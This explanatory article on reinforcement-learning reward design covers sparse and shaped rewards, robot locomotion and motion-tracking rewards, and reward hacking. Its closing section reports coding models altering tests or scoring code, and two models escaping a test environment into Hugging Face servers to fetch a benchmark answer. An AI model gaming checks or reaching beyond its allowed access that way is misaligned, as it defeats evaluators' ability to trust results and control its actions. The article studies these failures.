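|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | Yes | 5 | 3.2 million | What counts as success |
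| Goal reward with V* as potential | Yes | 1 | 3.2 million | The value of every cell |
| Breadcrumb reward | No | 1 | About 550 | Which cells are on the route |
| Mismatch charge | No | 1 | About 60 | The right action in every cell |

The V* reward contains the designer's whole solution without changing the goal. Its designer worked out the values without knowing about the door, yet going through the door earns 1 − 0.729, or about 0.27, while stepping right earns 0. A learner that tries the door will therefore prefer it at once. The breadcrumb reward takes less knowledge to write, but it makes the long walk better than going through the door.

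The reward of 0.066 for bumping into the wall is the opposite case. It contains no information about how to reach the goal, yet it replaces that goal. A reward that contains little of the solution can therefore still ruin the task. The point where description ends and programming begins on one of these scales does not mark the same boundary on the others.

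## Does added structure speed learning, and what does it cost?

Designers usually add structure to a reward to speed up learning. Researchers have tested whether this works, and whether it makes the final behaviour worse, by training learners on sparse and structured rewards for the same task.

### A robot arm that pays for every step

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. They compared three rewards:

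- The *guiding reward* was minus the distance to the target on each step outside it, and 1 on each step inside it. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps.
- The *contact reward* was 1 on each step inside the target and 0 otherwise, again for 1,000 steps.
- The *minimum-time reward* was −1 on each step until the fingertip came almost to rest in the target, which ended the episode. This is the same as the corridor's step charge.

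If an arm ran out of time in the minimum-time version, it moved to a new starting position but kept the same target, and the penalties kept adding up. Vasan and colleagues trained 30 learners on each reward with the same algorithm and settings. The arms learned faster with the guiding reward than with the minimum-time reward, and their progress varied less from run to run.

The final policies ranked in the opposite order. Arms trained on the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast as the others in an easy version of the task and about twice as fast in a hard version with a smaller target. They also stayed in the target longer. In the hard version, they earned more of the guiding reward than the arms trained on it.

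Vasan and colleagues warn that guiding rewards can bias a learner towards the behaviour their designer prefers. Such bias can't fully explain the results here, because a biased learner should still score best on its own reward. The contact reward also favours almost the same behaviour as the minimum-time reward. It is exactly 1 higher on every step, if steps after the end of an episode count as 0, so the fastest route to the target is best under both. Yet the arms trained on the contact reward also ended up slower.

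Part of the reason may be how much practice each arm got. An arm that reaches the target on step 50 of a 1,000-step episode spends the other 95 percent of the episode sitting there. In the minimum-time version, it starts a new attempt straight away. It also has to learn to stop, which the arms trained on the other two rewards struggled to do. The experiment changed both the reward and when the episode ends, so it cannot separate their effects.

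### How often an untrained arm hits the target

A learner gets no useful information from the minimum-time reward until some attempts end sooner than others. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained arm moving at random hit the target in 20,000 steps. The count depended heavily on the time limit for each attempt. A longer limit gives the arm more time to find the target, but it can also leave the arm stuck in an unhelpful position for longer. Learners did better with time limits that produced more hits.

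From these results, the researchers set a rule of thumb that about 10 hits on the target in 20,000 steps are enough. Their algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at this rate about one batch in eight includes a hit.

The rule allows an average of 2,000 steps per hit. In the ordinary corridor, an agent that chooses each move by coin toss meets this standard if the goal is up to 44 moves away. If every move left sends the agent back to the start, the limit falls to nine moves.

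The researchers then used the rule to set time limits for four real robots that learned from camera images. Two were robot arms and two were small wheeled robots that had to drive up to a sticky note or a charger. One of the arms, moving at random, hit its target 13 times with a limit of 6 seconds but only about 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. With the chosen limits, the robots learned all four tasks in 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience, not counting resets. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than policies trained on a guiding reward. Every robot task met the standard in advance, so only the simulations tested what happens when hits are rare.

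### Crystals and puzzles

In a task from materials science, a sparse reward caught up with a dense one but did not overtake it. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to align crystals for X-ray experiments. The program sees the pattern of spots that the crystal produces in an X-ray beam. It then turns the crystal until an axis of symmetry is within five degrees of the beam. The dense reward on step t was

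R_t = 100(d_{t−1} − d_t) / (d_0 √t)

where d_t is the angle that remains after step t and d_0 is the angle at the start. Closing half of the starting angle earns 50 on the first step but only 25 on the fourth, which encourages the program to be quick. It also earned 100 for reaching the target. The sparse alternative charged 1 per step and gave the same 100 on arrival.

In five training runs with each reward, the program learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end. The comparison used only cubic crystals, the easiest kind because several of their axes count as targets. For less symmetric crystals, Oppliger and colleagues made learning easier without changing the reward. They started the crystal within 15 degrees of the target and widened the range by 15 degrees whenever the success rate passed 90 percent. The trained program then needed fewer steps.

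In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, a dense reward worked better than a sparse, success-only one on FlowFree puzzles but not on mazes. The model already solved about two-thirds of the mazes, and training raised that to 72.9 percent with the sparse reward and 72.2 percent with the dense one. On FlowFree, its success rate stayed near 2.4 percent with the sparse reward but reached 7.9 percent with the dense one. Each test had 1,000 puzzles, so the difference on mazes could easily be chance, but the difference on FlowFree could not.

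In FlowFree, the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. The dense reward gave 0.35 of its weight to leaving the original dots in place, 0.30 to keeping each colour connected, 0.20 to filling the grid and 0.15 to joining the pairs. All four are properties of a solved puzzle, and none favours a particular route, so the designer could triple the success rate without putting any solution into the reward.

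Like DeepSeek's R1, the video model learns by comparing 16 attempts at each problem. The paper attributes the sparse reward's failure to groups in which all 16 attempts fail. If every puzzle were equally hard, though, a success rate of 2.4 percent would give about a third of the groups at least one success, so this couldn't be the full explanation. More likely, the model succeeds on a few easy puzzles and almost never on the rest.

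### A goal that is hard to hit

In these examples, the sparse reward worked where the untrained learner succeeded reasonably often. The mathematical model by Vastola and Rajan, in which a learner pursues a target through space, shows why this matters so much. Let E be the square of the distance between the learner's aim and the target, measured in units of the target's *effective size*. The effective size combines the actual width of the target with the spread of the learner's random exploration. As the learner trains, E shrinks at a rate proportional to

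E × e^(−E/2)

The second factor reflects how rarely the learner hits the target. It is 0.61 at a distance of one unit, 0.011 at three units and 0.0000037 at five. This factor therefore slows a learner that begins five units away about 160,000 times as much as one that begins one unit away.

A learner can avoid most of this slowdown by exploring more widely when it is far from the target. If the spread of its exploration scales with the remaining distance, learning time grows with the cube of the initial distance instead of exponentially. However, the best exploration spreads out along the line to the target, so using it requires knowing where the target is.

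Vastola and Rajan also found a case where the learner gets a similar benefit without this knowledge. If the target's position varies a lot between episodes, the first stage of learning makes the learner's aim more variable, so it hits the target more often. A more varied task can therefore be easier to learn.

### Partial credit at the end

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied tasks where the learner chooses one action at a time. They measure difficulty by how much work a very simple learner would need. At each step, this learner tries every possible sequence of k actions. It follows each sequence with random actions until the end of the episode, repeats this m times and averages the results. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. With A possible actions and T steps in an episode, it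 needs T²A^H steps in total, where

H = k + log_A m

The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of H that lets the learner find the best policy at least half the time. A task with a small effective horizon should be easy even if its episodes are long.

Suppose a task consists of ten choices between two actions, and a single wrong choice rules out any further reward. Under a success-only reward, the learner gets 1 for making all ten choices correctly. After a correct first choice, random play completes the task an average of once in 512 attempts, and after a wrong one it never does. The learner needs hundreds of attempts to tell which first action is correct.

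Suppose the learner gets 1 for each correct choice before its first mistake. Random play then earns an average of about 2 after a correct first choice and 0 after a wrong one, so trying each first choice once is enough to tell which is correct. Giving the learner the same total at the end of the episode changes neither these averages nor the effective horizon. This delayed reward is still easy to learn from because it gives credit for partial success, though it would seem hard by the measure of lookahead, since the learner gets nothing until the tenth step. The FlowFree reward also gives partial credit at the end, once the model has finished the video.

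Laidlaw and colleagues tested their measure, the effective horizon, on 155 deterministic video games and grid worlds. In 104 of them, a player could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would give the best average result if every later action were random. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these 104 environments but in only 15 of the other 51. Across the environments that PPO solved, predictions based on the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps it needed, compared with 0.69 for the best of four earlier measures.

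The effective horizon was worse at predicting the effect of added structure. Across 77 versions of the grid worlds with potential-based shaping, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. An earlier measure did better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon also leaves out a learner's ability to apply what it has learned in one state to similar states, and calculating it exactly required listing every state.

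The effective horizon also depends on how the learner behaves at the start. Suppose the learner in the ten-choice task begins with a policy that makes each choice correctly 90 percent of the time. After a correct first choice, it completes the task in 39 percent of its attempts, compared with 0.2 percent for random play, so the same success-only reward becomes easy to learn from.

### Ruling out places to search

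Learners that explore by optimism often give themselves a bonus for trying what they know least about. Without guidance, such a learner may have to visit every state at least once. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proved that a rough estimate of the optimal values can spare it much of this exploration.

The designer provides a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state s, and a factor β large enough that the true best value V*(s) never exceeds βṼ(s). The learner caps its own estimate for each state at βṼ(s). It also scales its exploration bonuses by the guess, so it explores states with low guesses less. If an action's reward plus the cap on the next state is less than the best value available from the current state, the action cannot be best. The learner soon abandons that action, along with every state it can reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues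 showed that the main part of the reward lost during learning then depends on the number of remaining states, which may be far fewer than the total.

In their simulations, how much the guess helped depended on the task. It helped a lot in a maze where the learner started in the middle, with the goal on the left and many useless cells on the right, because the learner could rule out the right side early. It helped much less in a maze with a single corridor from start to goal, which had no wrong branches to rule out. Guesses off by a factor of up to 1.5 did little harm, but much larger errors slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal.

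This method uses the designer's knowledge to guide exploration and leaves the task reward unchanged. The bonuses fade with experience, so the learner can still find the best policy. If the ceiling is too low, however, the learner could give up the best route. To reduce this risk, Gupta and colleagues also tested a version that chooses β during training. It did about as well as the version with a known β when the guesses were fairly accurate.

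### Evidence from language models

If the initial chance of success matters so much, a stronger starting model should need less structure in its reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by directly changing a model's chance of producing a particular film quotation. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some copies of the model to produce the quotation more often and others to avoid it. With a reward only for success, the copies trained to produce it learned quickly, while those trained to avoid it never learned.

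The unmodified Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5 percent of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, also unmodified, produced it about 0.5 percent of the time and never learned.

These results don't establish a general threshold for the starting success rate. A rate of 3.5 percent was enough here, while 2.4 percent was not enough in FlowFree, and Vasan and colleagues' arms needed to hit the target on only one step in 2,000. One difference from FlowFree is that the same quotation is correct every time, so each success reinforces the same behaviour, whereas each FlowFree puzzle has its own solution and a success on one may help little with another.

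Clay and colleagues found that a dense reward could teach a model behaviour it almost never produced at the start. When the task was to produce a quotation, the dense reward depended on how many characters the model would have to add, remove or change to correct its answer. For a competition maths problem, a second language model graded the answer, giving credit for each of five parts of the correct solution. Structure can therefore make up for a weak starting model. But the designers had to know the quotation and the solution to write these rewards, and they could have trained the model to imitate them directly. The FlowFree reward, by contrast, required only the rules of the puzzle.

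*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) shows that the need for structure can differ even between models of similar size. The models learned to put the parts of a document back in order. LLaMA-3.1-8B did about as well when only a perfect answer was rewarded as it did with partial credit, but Qwen2.5-7B did much worse without partial credit. The paper suggests that rare rewards made Qwen's training unstable.

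Rare success is also a problem in programming. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Only about 5 percent of its attempts passed any test. Its developer made the training run stable, but the model did not learn to fix any new bugs. The set also had only about 280 bugs, and the final reward did not indicate which of about ten commands had mattered.

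But a stronger model does not always solve the problem. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a Linux terminal, some of which took more than 300 commands. Before this training, the model solved 43.8 percent of the tasks on a standard benchmark. Yet in the first reinforcement learning campaign, which rewarded only complete success, it never did better than the version trained on examples.

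For a later run, Yang and colleagues rewarded the model for the number of automatic checks its work passed. Its success rate on the benchmark rose from 49.4 to 64.0 percent. As with the ten choices, the model received its partial credit all at once, at the end. The two runs used different training tasks, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The training tasks may also have been harder than the benchmark, in which case success on them would have been rare after all.

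These results suggest that a stronger model needs less structure for a given task, but developers also give stronger models longer tasks, where complete success may again be rare.

One drawback of partial credit is that a model can earn it without getting closer to finishing the task. Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose checks were too weak to show that the model had done the work. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) warns that, similarly, a model rewarded for logically correct steps can write many true statements that don't help solve the problem, so the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one that solves the most problems. The paper's method gives partial credit by comparing each attempt with a reference solution, so someone has to provide a solution for every training task.

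## What the learner still contributes when the reward prescribes the movement

Walking robots are a good test of whether the learner does more than copy a reward that is detailed enough to make learning quick, because researchers train them on everything from a target speed to a complete recorded dance. The policy sends each joint a target position many times a second, and a simple controller turns the target into a motor torque. Researchers usually train the policy in simulation, then run it on the real robot.

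### A target speed and a few limits

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained two humanoid robots to walk with fewer than ten reward terms. The main terms reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Others encourage it to lift its feet to a set height, keep them parallel and uncrossed, stay upright, avoid extreme joint positions and move smoothly. The robot also gets a small reward for every time step on which it has not fallen.

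*Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses a similarly short list for four-legged robots, with these weights:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 1.5 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.75 |
| Moving up or down | −2.0 |
| Rolling or pitching | −0.05 |
| Motor torque | −0.0002 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 |
| Change in action | −0.01 |
| Time the feet spend in the air | 0.01 |

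The speed term is 1.5 × exp(−error²/0.5²). If the command is 1 metre a second, the robot earns 1.5 per step at that speed, 0.55 at half that speed and 0.03 for standing still. It earns the same whichever leg it moves first. The weights are not directly comparable because they multiply quantities in different units. If 12 motors each produce 10 newton metres, the squared torques add up to 1,200, so the tiny torque weight subtracts 0.24 from the reward.

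In Seo and colleagues' work, the designers specified the speed and some limits on posture. The learner worked out when to move each leg, how far to bend it and how to recover from a push. In the hardest version, the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds, but no reward term described how to recover. Two learning algorithms mastered this version within 15 minutes on one graphics card. PPO, a more common algorithm, struggled with the strongest pushes under the same reward, so the reward alone was not enough to produce the recovery.

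The designers also guided the learning in ways outside the reward. They ended an episode when anything but a foot touched the ground, added mirror images of the robot's experience to encourage a symmetrical walk, and gradually increased the penalties during training.

### Twenty terms or more

Seo and colleagues contrast their reward with the usual lists of more than 20 terms. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list, with 21 terms, for TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms.

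| Purpose | Terms and weights |
|---|---|
| Following commands | Forward speed 1.2; sideways speed 1.2; turning rate 2.2; not turning without a command 0.4 |
| Manner of moving | Body height 2.0; body orientation 1.6; little sideways roll 1.4; smooth body motion 0.6; position of the moving foot 0.45 and its direction 0.45; position of the standing foot 0.25 and its direction 0.25; feet touching the ground on schedule 0.9; equal force on both feet 0.7; joints near their default angles 0.18 |
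| Penalties (size only) | Change in action 0.001; energy 0.0004; joint limits 0.4; power at contact 0.015; impact force 0.5; landing speed 2.0 |

The weights on how the robot moves add up to about 8.8, compared with 4.6 for matching the commanded speeds and turning rate. The foot targets come from a formula based on Marc Raibert's work on legged robots in the 1980s. For a speed of 0.8 metres a second, it sets a step of about 0.4 metres every half second, then calculates a smooth path for the foot through the air.

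The designers had therefore decided where and when each foot should land. The learner still had to find joint commands that would put each foot there while keeping a 100-kilogram robot upright.

### Step timing and posture

Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, split the problem into two stages. In the first, a policy learns to generate a motion for the whole body in a simplified simulator, which treats the robot as one rigid block with weightless limbs. The reward has 16 terms:

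| Purpose | Terms and weights |
|---|---|
| Task | Commanded speed 16; commanded turning rate 8 |
| Step timing | Feet on the ground when standing 4; departing from the normal step period −2.5; departing from the normal moment of lift-off −10 |
| Posture | Upright body at a set height 5; flat feet when standing 1; hands on a set path 10 |
| Restraint | Change in action −1; joint acceleration −0.0003; joint limits −5; self-collision −2; acceleration of hands and feet −0.005; error in the body's overall motion −0.5; moving when told to stand −1; leg torque −1 |

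Some of these terms constrain the policy only weakly. A step period 20 percent longer than normal lowers the reward by about 0.6, while the speed term adds up to 16, so the policy can change its rhythm when the speed requires it. But it can't change how its feet alternate, because the simulator always keeps the right foot half a cycle behind the left, so here again the reward contains only part of what the designers prescribed.

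The hands have a large weight in the reward even though they barely affect the simplified robot. Ghansah and colleagues included them because a natural arm swing gives a better motion to follow in the second stage, where another policy learns to reproduce the generated motion with a realistic model of the robot. The designers supplied the rhythm, the posture and the path of the hands. The first policy learned how to combine them at different speeds, and the second learned the joint commands. The robot could then run at about 2.8 metres a second, run backwards, turn and hop on one leg.

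Foot placement can also be the goal. *Mind Your Steps* (2026) trains humanoids to step accurately on chosen footholds. Its reward gives a weight of 6 to moving each foot within its allotted period, 4 to not slipping and 3 to smooth actions. A robot crossing stepping stones has to put its feet in particular places, so rewarding foot placement describes the task, whereas on a flat floor the same reward would suggest how to do the task.

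### Matching a recorded motion

The most prescriptive rewards compare the robot with a recording at every moment. DeepMimic (Peng et al., 2018) popularised this approach by training simulated characters to imitate recorded people. Its reward compared the body's pose, the positions of the hands and feet, the centre of mass and the velocities with those in the recording.

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, brought a simple version of this reward to a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. For each of four quantities, they average the squared error e over selected parts of the body and convert it into a reward:

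exp(−e/σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. *SP-HLM* (2026), which builds on this reward, lists these weights and scales:

| Quantity | Weight | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Position of body parts | 1.0 | 0.3 metres |
| Orientation of body parts | 1.0 | 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) |
| Velocity | 1.0 | 1.0 metres a second |
| Rate of rotation | 1.0 | 3.14 radians a second |

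The position term is 0.89 if every part is 10 centimetres from its target and 0.37 if every part is 30 centimetres away. The remaining terms are penalties, with weights of 0.1 for changes in action, 10 for exceeding joint limits and 0.1 for unwanted contacts. Designers can add terms with a weight of 0.5 for the position and orientation of the torso or pelvis. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* gives the same weights for a motion tracker, and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses almost the same terms.

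With this reward and a single set of training settings, the real robot performed two cartwheels in a row, jumped while spinning 360 degrees and imitated an elderly person's walk.

The recording supplies the path of the body, but not the motor commands. The G1's controller makes each joint behave somewhat like a spring, applying a torque that depends on the gap between the target angle and the actual one. Suppose a bent knee needs 40 newton metres to hold the robot up, and the stiffness is 100 newton metres per radian. The policy then has to set the target 0.4 radians beyond the angle the knee should hold. If it sent the recorded angle instead, the knee would sag. Liao and colleagues give the policy the recorded joint angles only to show how far the motion has progressed, not for it to track directly.

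The policy also has to learn to balance and to recover from pushes. To allow for this, Liao and colleagues shift the targets horizontally with the robot and turn them to face the way it faces. A robot that has stumbled half a metre to the side can then continue the dance from there instead of rushing back.

Even with a complete set of targets, the hardest motions were difficult to learn. When training episodes started at evenly distributed points in three recordings of several minutes each, the policies got stuck at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a difficult balance, and had not learned the recordings after 30,000 rounds of training. When episodes started more often shortly before the points where the robot tended to fail, the policies learned all three recordings within 10,000 rounds. The reward was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from changing where the episodes started.

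### Why a short reward can prescribe more

BeyondMimic's main reward has seven terms, a third as many as TOCABI's, but it prescribes much more of the movement. Each tracking term compares the robot with a file of recorded data. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar reward that tracks 14 parts of the body. Position and orientation take three numbers each, so 14 parts need 84 numbers per frame. At 50 frames a second, a three-minute recording contains about 750,000 target numbers. Many are redundant because the parts are connected, but they still far outnumber the weights in any of these rewards.

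If the designer replaces a recording of a walk with one of a cartwheel, the robot will learn the cartwheel with the same reward terms and weights. With a reward for matching speed, the designer would have to write new terms to describe the cartwheel.

The number of reward terms also depends on how one groups them. *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with only five terms, but it counts all the comparisons between the robot's body and the recording as one term. Another term makes the same comparison for the position and orientation of an object, such as a box the robot carries.

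OmniRetarget shows how much of the designer's knowledge has moved into the recordings. A person's motion does not fit a robot, because the two have different proportions and joints. If a program simply places the robot's hands at the scaled positions of the person's hands, the robot's hands may end up inside the box. OmniRetarget connects points on the body, the object and the ground in a mesh, then finds robot poses that distort the mesh as little as possible without letting feet slide, joints bend to impossible angles or solid parts pass through each other.

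Yang and colleagues trained policies on recordings adapted by this method and three others, using the same training settings from BeyondMimic. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts in simulation.

| Method of adapting the recordings | Handling objects | Moving over terrain |
|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 82.2 | 94.7 |
| PHC | 71.3 | 52.6 |
| GMR | 50.8 | 78.9 |
| VideoMimic | 3.9 | 51.8 |

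Success varied widely between motions, and the other methods might do better with different settings. But the reward formula did not change, so the gap between success rates of 3.9 and 82.2 percent came from the recordings. When the robot only had to move on flat ground, policies trained on OmniRetarget's recordings and those trained on an existing high-quality set both succeeded every time.

A recording can also help in ways that do not appear in the reward. Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained robot hands to use scissors and a screwdriver, each from a single human demonstration. Their reward depends mainly on the tool, with a weight of 1.5 on the tool's position, 0.05 on the wrist's, and no term for the positions of the fingers.

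The demonstration nevertheless had a large influence on the fingers, most of which does not appear in the reward formula. The policy learned corrections to the finger positions in the adapted demonstration. Training episodes also started from points along the demonstration, so the learner could practise cutting before it had learned to pick up the scissors. When Feng and colleagues replaced their adapted demonstration with one that ignored the contact between hand and tool, but kept the same training settings and reward formula, success with the scissors on one robot hand fell from 99.8 to 2.0 percent.

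### Looking only at the next reward

A practical way to tell whether a solution was learned or written into the reward is to check whether a learner could succeed by maximising only the next reward. Measures of lookahead use this idea. A learner that does this with a motion-tracking reward may not succeed, even though the reward gives a target for every moment.

Suppose a robot is imitating a person standing on one leg when a push unbalances the robot. The four tracking terms are worth at most 4 per step. If the robot holds the pose, it earns 3.8 per step for 20 steps, then falls, which ends the episode. If it puts its other foot down, it earns only 2.4 per step for 20 steps, but 3.8 per step from then on. A learner that considers only the next reward will hold the pose and fall. Putting the foot down is better only if γ is above about 0.94. The learner therefore still has to work out when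 to abandon the pose that the reward prescribes.

Seo and colleagues found that a discount factor of γ = 0.97 worked well for walking at a commanded speed, while γ = 0.99 was better for imitating a dance. A reward 100 time steps away keeps 37 percent of its value at 0.99 but only 5 percent at 0.97. So the task with the more prescriptive reward benefited from giving more weight to later rewards. But the dance was also harder than walking, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

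### Leaving terms out

Another test is to remove a reward term and retrain the robot. If the robot still learns the behaviour, the learner can find it without that term, although overlapping terms may still be encouraging it. If not, the term was supplying something the learner did not find by itself.

When Cha and colleagues trained TOCABI without the calculated foot paths, its movements became jerky and unbalanced, especially when it walked sideways. Its smooth walk had therefore come partly from the paths. Seo and colleagues' robots walked well without such paths, but they were different robots trained with different methods, so the two results do not conflict. Ghansah and colleagues have left similar tests of FORGE to future work.

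Removing a term can also let the learner improve on the movement the designer prescribed. Yang and colleagues wanted the G1 to run at a wall and flip backwards off it. The human foot in the recording bends to keep its grip on the wall, but the robot's rigid foot has to press against the wall at a flatter angle. The team therefore removed the foot joints from the orientation targets. They also let the hands and feet stray by 0.5 metres, up from 0.25, before ending an episode. With the foot orientation no longer prescribed, the robot could learn a suitable way to place its feet, and the flip succeeded in all five attempts on the real robot.

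### Changing the body or the ground

A fixed list of movements should fail when the robot's weight or the ground changes, unless the policy has also learned to adjust. FORGE's policies trained only on flat ground, but the real robot ran on sloping grass and hopped on sand. The reference motion described neither surface, so the tracking policy must have supplied the adjustments.

Cha and colleagues show that this ability depends heavily on training. They compared three methods of preparing TOCABI for differences between simulation and reality. One varied properties such as mass and friction from episode to episode. Their own method disturbed the joint torques using small neural networks with random weights, and the disturbances depended on what the robot was doing.

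With heavier feet and extra batteries, the real robot then had to cross a soft gym mat. The policies from all three training runs with varied properties fell, while those from all three runs with the new method crossed the mat. A further test in simulation added springs to the joints, which none of the policies had experienced in training. At a commanded speed of 0.8 metres a second, the policies trained on varied properties averaged no forward speed, and those trained with the new method averaged 0.36. The reward had prescribed the same walk for all the policies, but their experience in training determined whether they could still walk under these new conditions.

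Motion tracking has trouble with larger changes. When Yang and colleagues varied the shape and position of a box during training but kept the same reference motion, the method worked poorly because the policies struggled to explore far from the recording. When they instead calculated a new reference for each variation, the policies succeeded 79.1 percent of the time, close to the 82.2 percent for the original motions. The learner could adjust its balance and forces, but a program had to work out where the hands should go.

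### Comparing with imitation and planning

Unlike the corridor's matching reward, a human recording does not give the designer a policy to run directly, because it contains no motor commands for the robot. Feng and colleagues tested SPIDER as a possible substitute, a program that uses a physics simulator to turn a demonstration into a feasible robot motion. Its planned motions succeeded in none of four combinations of robot hand and tool, while the learned policies succeeded at least 98.7 percent of the time in simulation. Under SPIDER's plans, the tools strayed from the demonstration by an average of 117 to 176 millimetres, compared with 5 to 7 millimetres under the learned policies.

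A better planner might narrow this gap. On the real hands, the learned policies succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts on three of the four combinations, but failed every attempt with ordinary scissors on the WUJI hand. Feng and colleagues suspect that the simulation did not accurately model that hand's motors or the shape of the scissors.

Direct imitation becomes possible once reinforcement learning has found the motor commands, which the human recordings lack. Liao and colleagues recorded the actions of their trained tracking policies, then trained another model to imitate both the motions and the actions. In simulation, this model stayed upright in all 50 trials of walking with disturbances. It also followed a sequence of joystick commands in 80 percent of trials, although the original policies had learned only to follow recordings.

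### Behaviour the designer did not foresee

A behaviour that appears in neither the reward nor the recording is also evidence of learning. When Liao and colleagues ran their policies on the real robot, it sometimes had to regain its balance while standing on one leg before completing the motion. The recordings did not show this, because the person had not lost balance at those moments.

Rewards for speed leave more room for such discoveries because they allow many different gaits. Motion tracking restricts discovery through both the reward and the rules for ending an episode. In BeyondMimic, an episode ends if the height of the robot's torso or of a hand or foot differs too much from the recording. If the recording shows a high jump, the learner can still discover how to make it, but it can't discover that an easier step forward would have been enough, because the episode ends before the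 robot can benefit from stepping.

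## Does structure in the reward prevent or cause unintended behaviour?

A learner that can discover an easier step can also discover a method the designer would have forbidden. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a learner earns high reward in a way the designer did not want. Some think every term added to a reward gives the learner one more thing to exploit. Others think that rewarding only the goal leaves the learner free to reach it by methods nobody wants.

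In the corridor example, structure in the reward can either prevent or cause unintended behaviour. So far, the door in cell 1 has been a harmless shortcut that the designer overlooked. If it instead led through a neighbour's garden, where the designer would never have allowed anyone to go, a learner given the goal reward would still take it and trample the garden. The midpoint bonus would prevent this by making the long walk worth more. When the door is harmless, the same bonus keeps the learner from taking a good route. The designer doesn't know about the door in either case.

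A bonus of 0.3 for each step to the right also keeps the learner out of the garden, but it then walks back and forth near the goal forever. The same reward term can therefore prevent one kind of hacking and cause another. Potential-based shaping does neither, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and that policy still enters the garden. A penalty of more than about 0.27 for using the door would solve the problem without side effects, but only a designer who knows about the door can add it.

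### Rewards for something other than the goal

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward. The score gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The program found three targets that kept reappearing and circled through them instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had not added any terms to the reward to guide the program. The score was a *proxy*, a stand-in for the real goal, and it had worked for human players because they assume a race is meant to be finished.

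A prize for finishing might not have stopped the circling. Suppose each circle takes 10 seconds and earns 3 points, while completing the rest of the course earns 30. Circling for more than 100 seconds then earns more than finishing. A 50-point prize for finishing only raises that threshold to 267 seconds.

In 2017, DeepMind trained a robot arm to stack one brick on another, with an added reward for lifting the first brick. This reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, so the arm flipped the brick over. An upside-down brick has its underside as high above the table as a brick stacked on another of the same size, and the reward did not account for which way up the brick was or what it rested on.

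In both cases, the learner could collect the reward without getting any closer to the goal. The same was true of the bicycle that rode in circles and the 20 runs in which Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded progress without penalising retreat. If the designers had rewarded finishing and stacking directly and turned the other terms into potentials, neither trick would have gained the learner anything in the long run.

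### Rewards for the result alone

Leaving out guidance doesn't prevent such tricks. In the cases below, the score depended only on a result or a condition, and the system met it in an unintended way. Sims's creatures and GenProg involved simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning, but evolution also keeps whatever scores well.

| System | What the score specified | What it omitted | What happened |
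|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Sims's simulated creatures (1994) | Reaching a target | Walking or crawling there | Tall, rigid creatures reached the target by falling over |
| Lego Mindstorms robot (2004) | Staying on a marked path | Following the path forwards | The robot zigzagged backwards along the first straight stretch |
| GenProg, a bug-fixing program | A list with no sorting errors | Keeping the contents of the list | The program cut the list short |
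| GenProg, in another test | Output that matched a stored file | Leaving the file alone | The program deleted the file |

The Mindstorms robot's designers corrected its unintended behaviour by giving the reward more structure, adding a term for moving forward. Sims instead changed the environment, making taller creatures start farther from the target, and kept the score the same.

The most important cases now come from language models that write software. Their reward often depends on whether a program passes a set of tests. Such a reward doesn't require the program to work on inputs the tests don't cover, or the model to leave the tests unchanged. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that models had altered the tests or the scoring code, or copied a reference solution they had found. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which repeated earlier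 experiments with open models, found consistent reward hacking across a range of models and training settings.

Stronger models can search more widely for an answer. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to fetch the solution to a benchmark problem. They were being tested, not trained on a reward, but the scoring had the same gap because a correct solution counted wherever it came from.

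These cases show how each kind of failure happens, but not which is more common. People collect them because they are surprising, and nobody has counted the bare and structured rewards that worked as intended.

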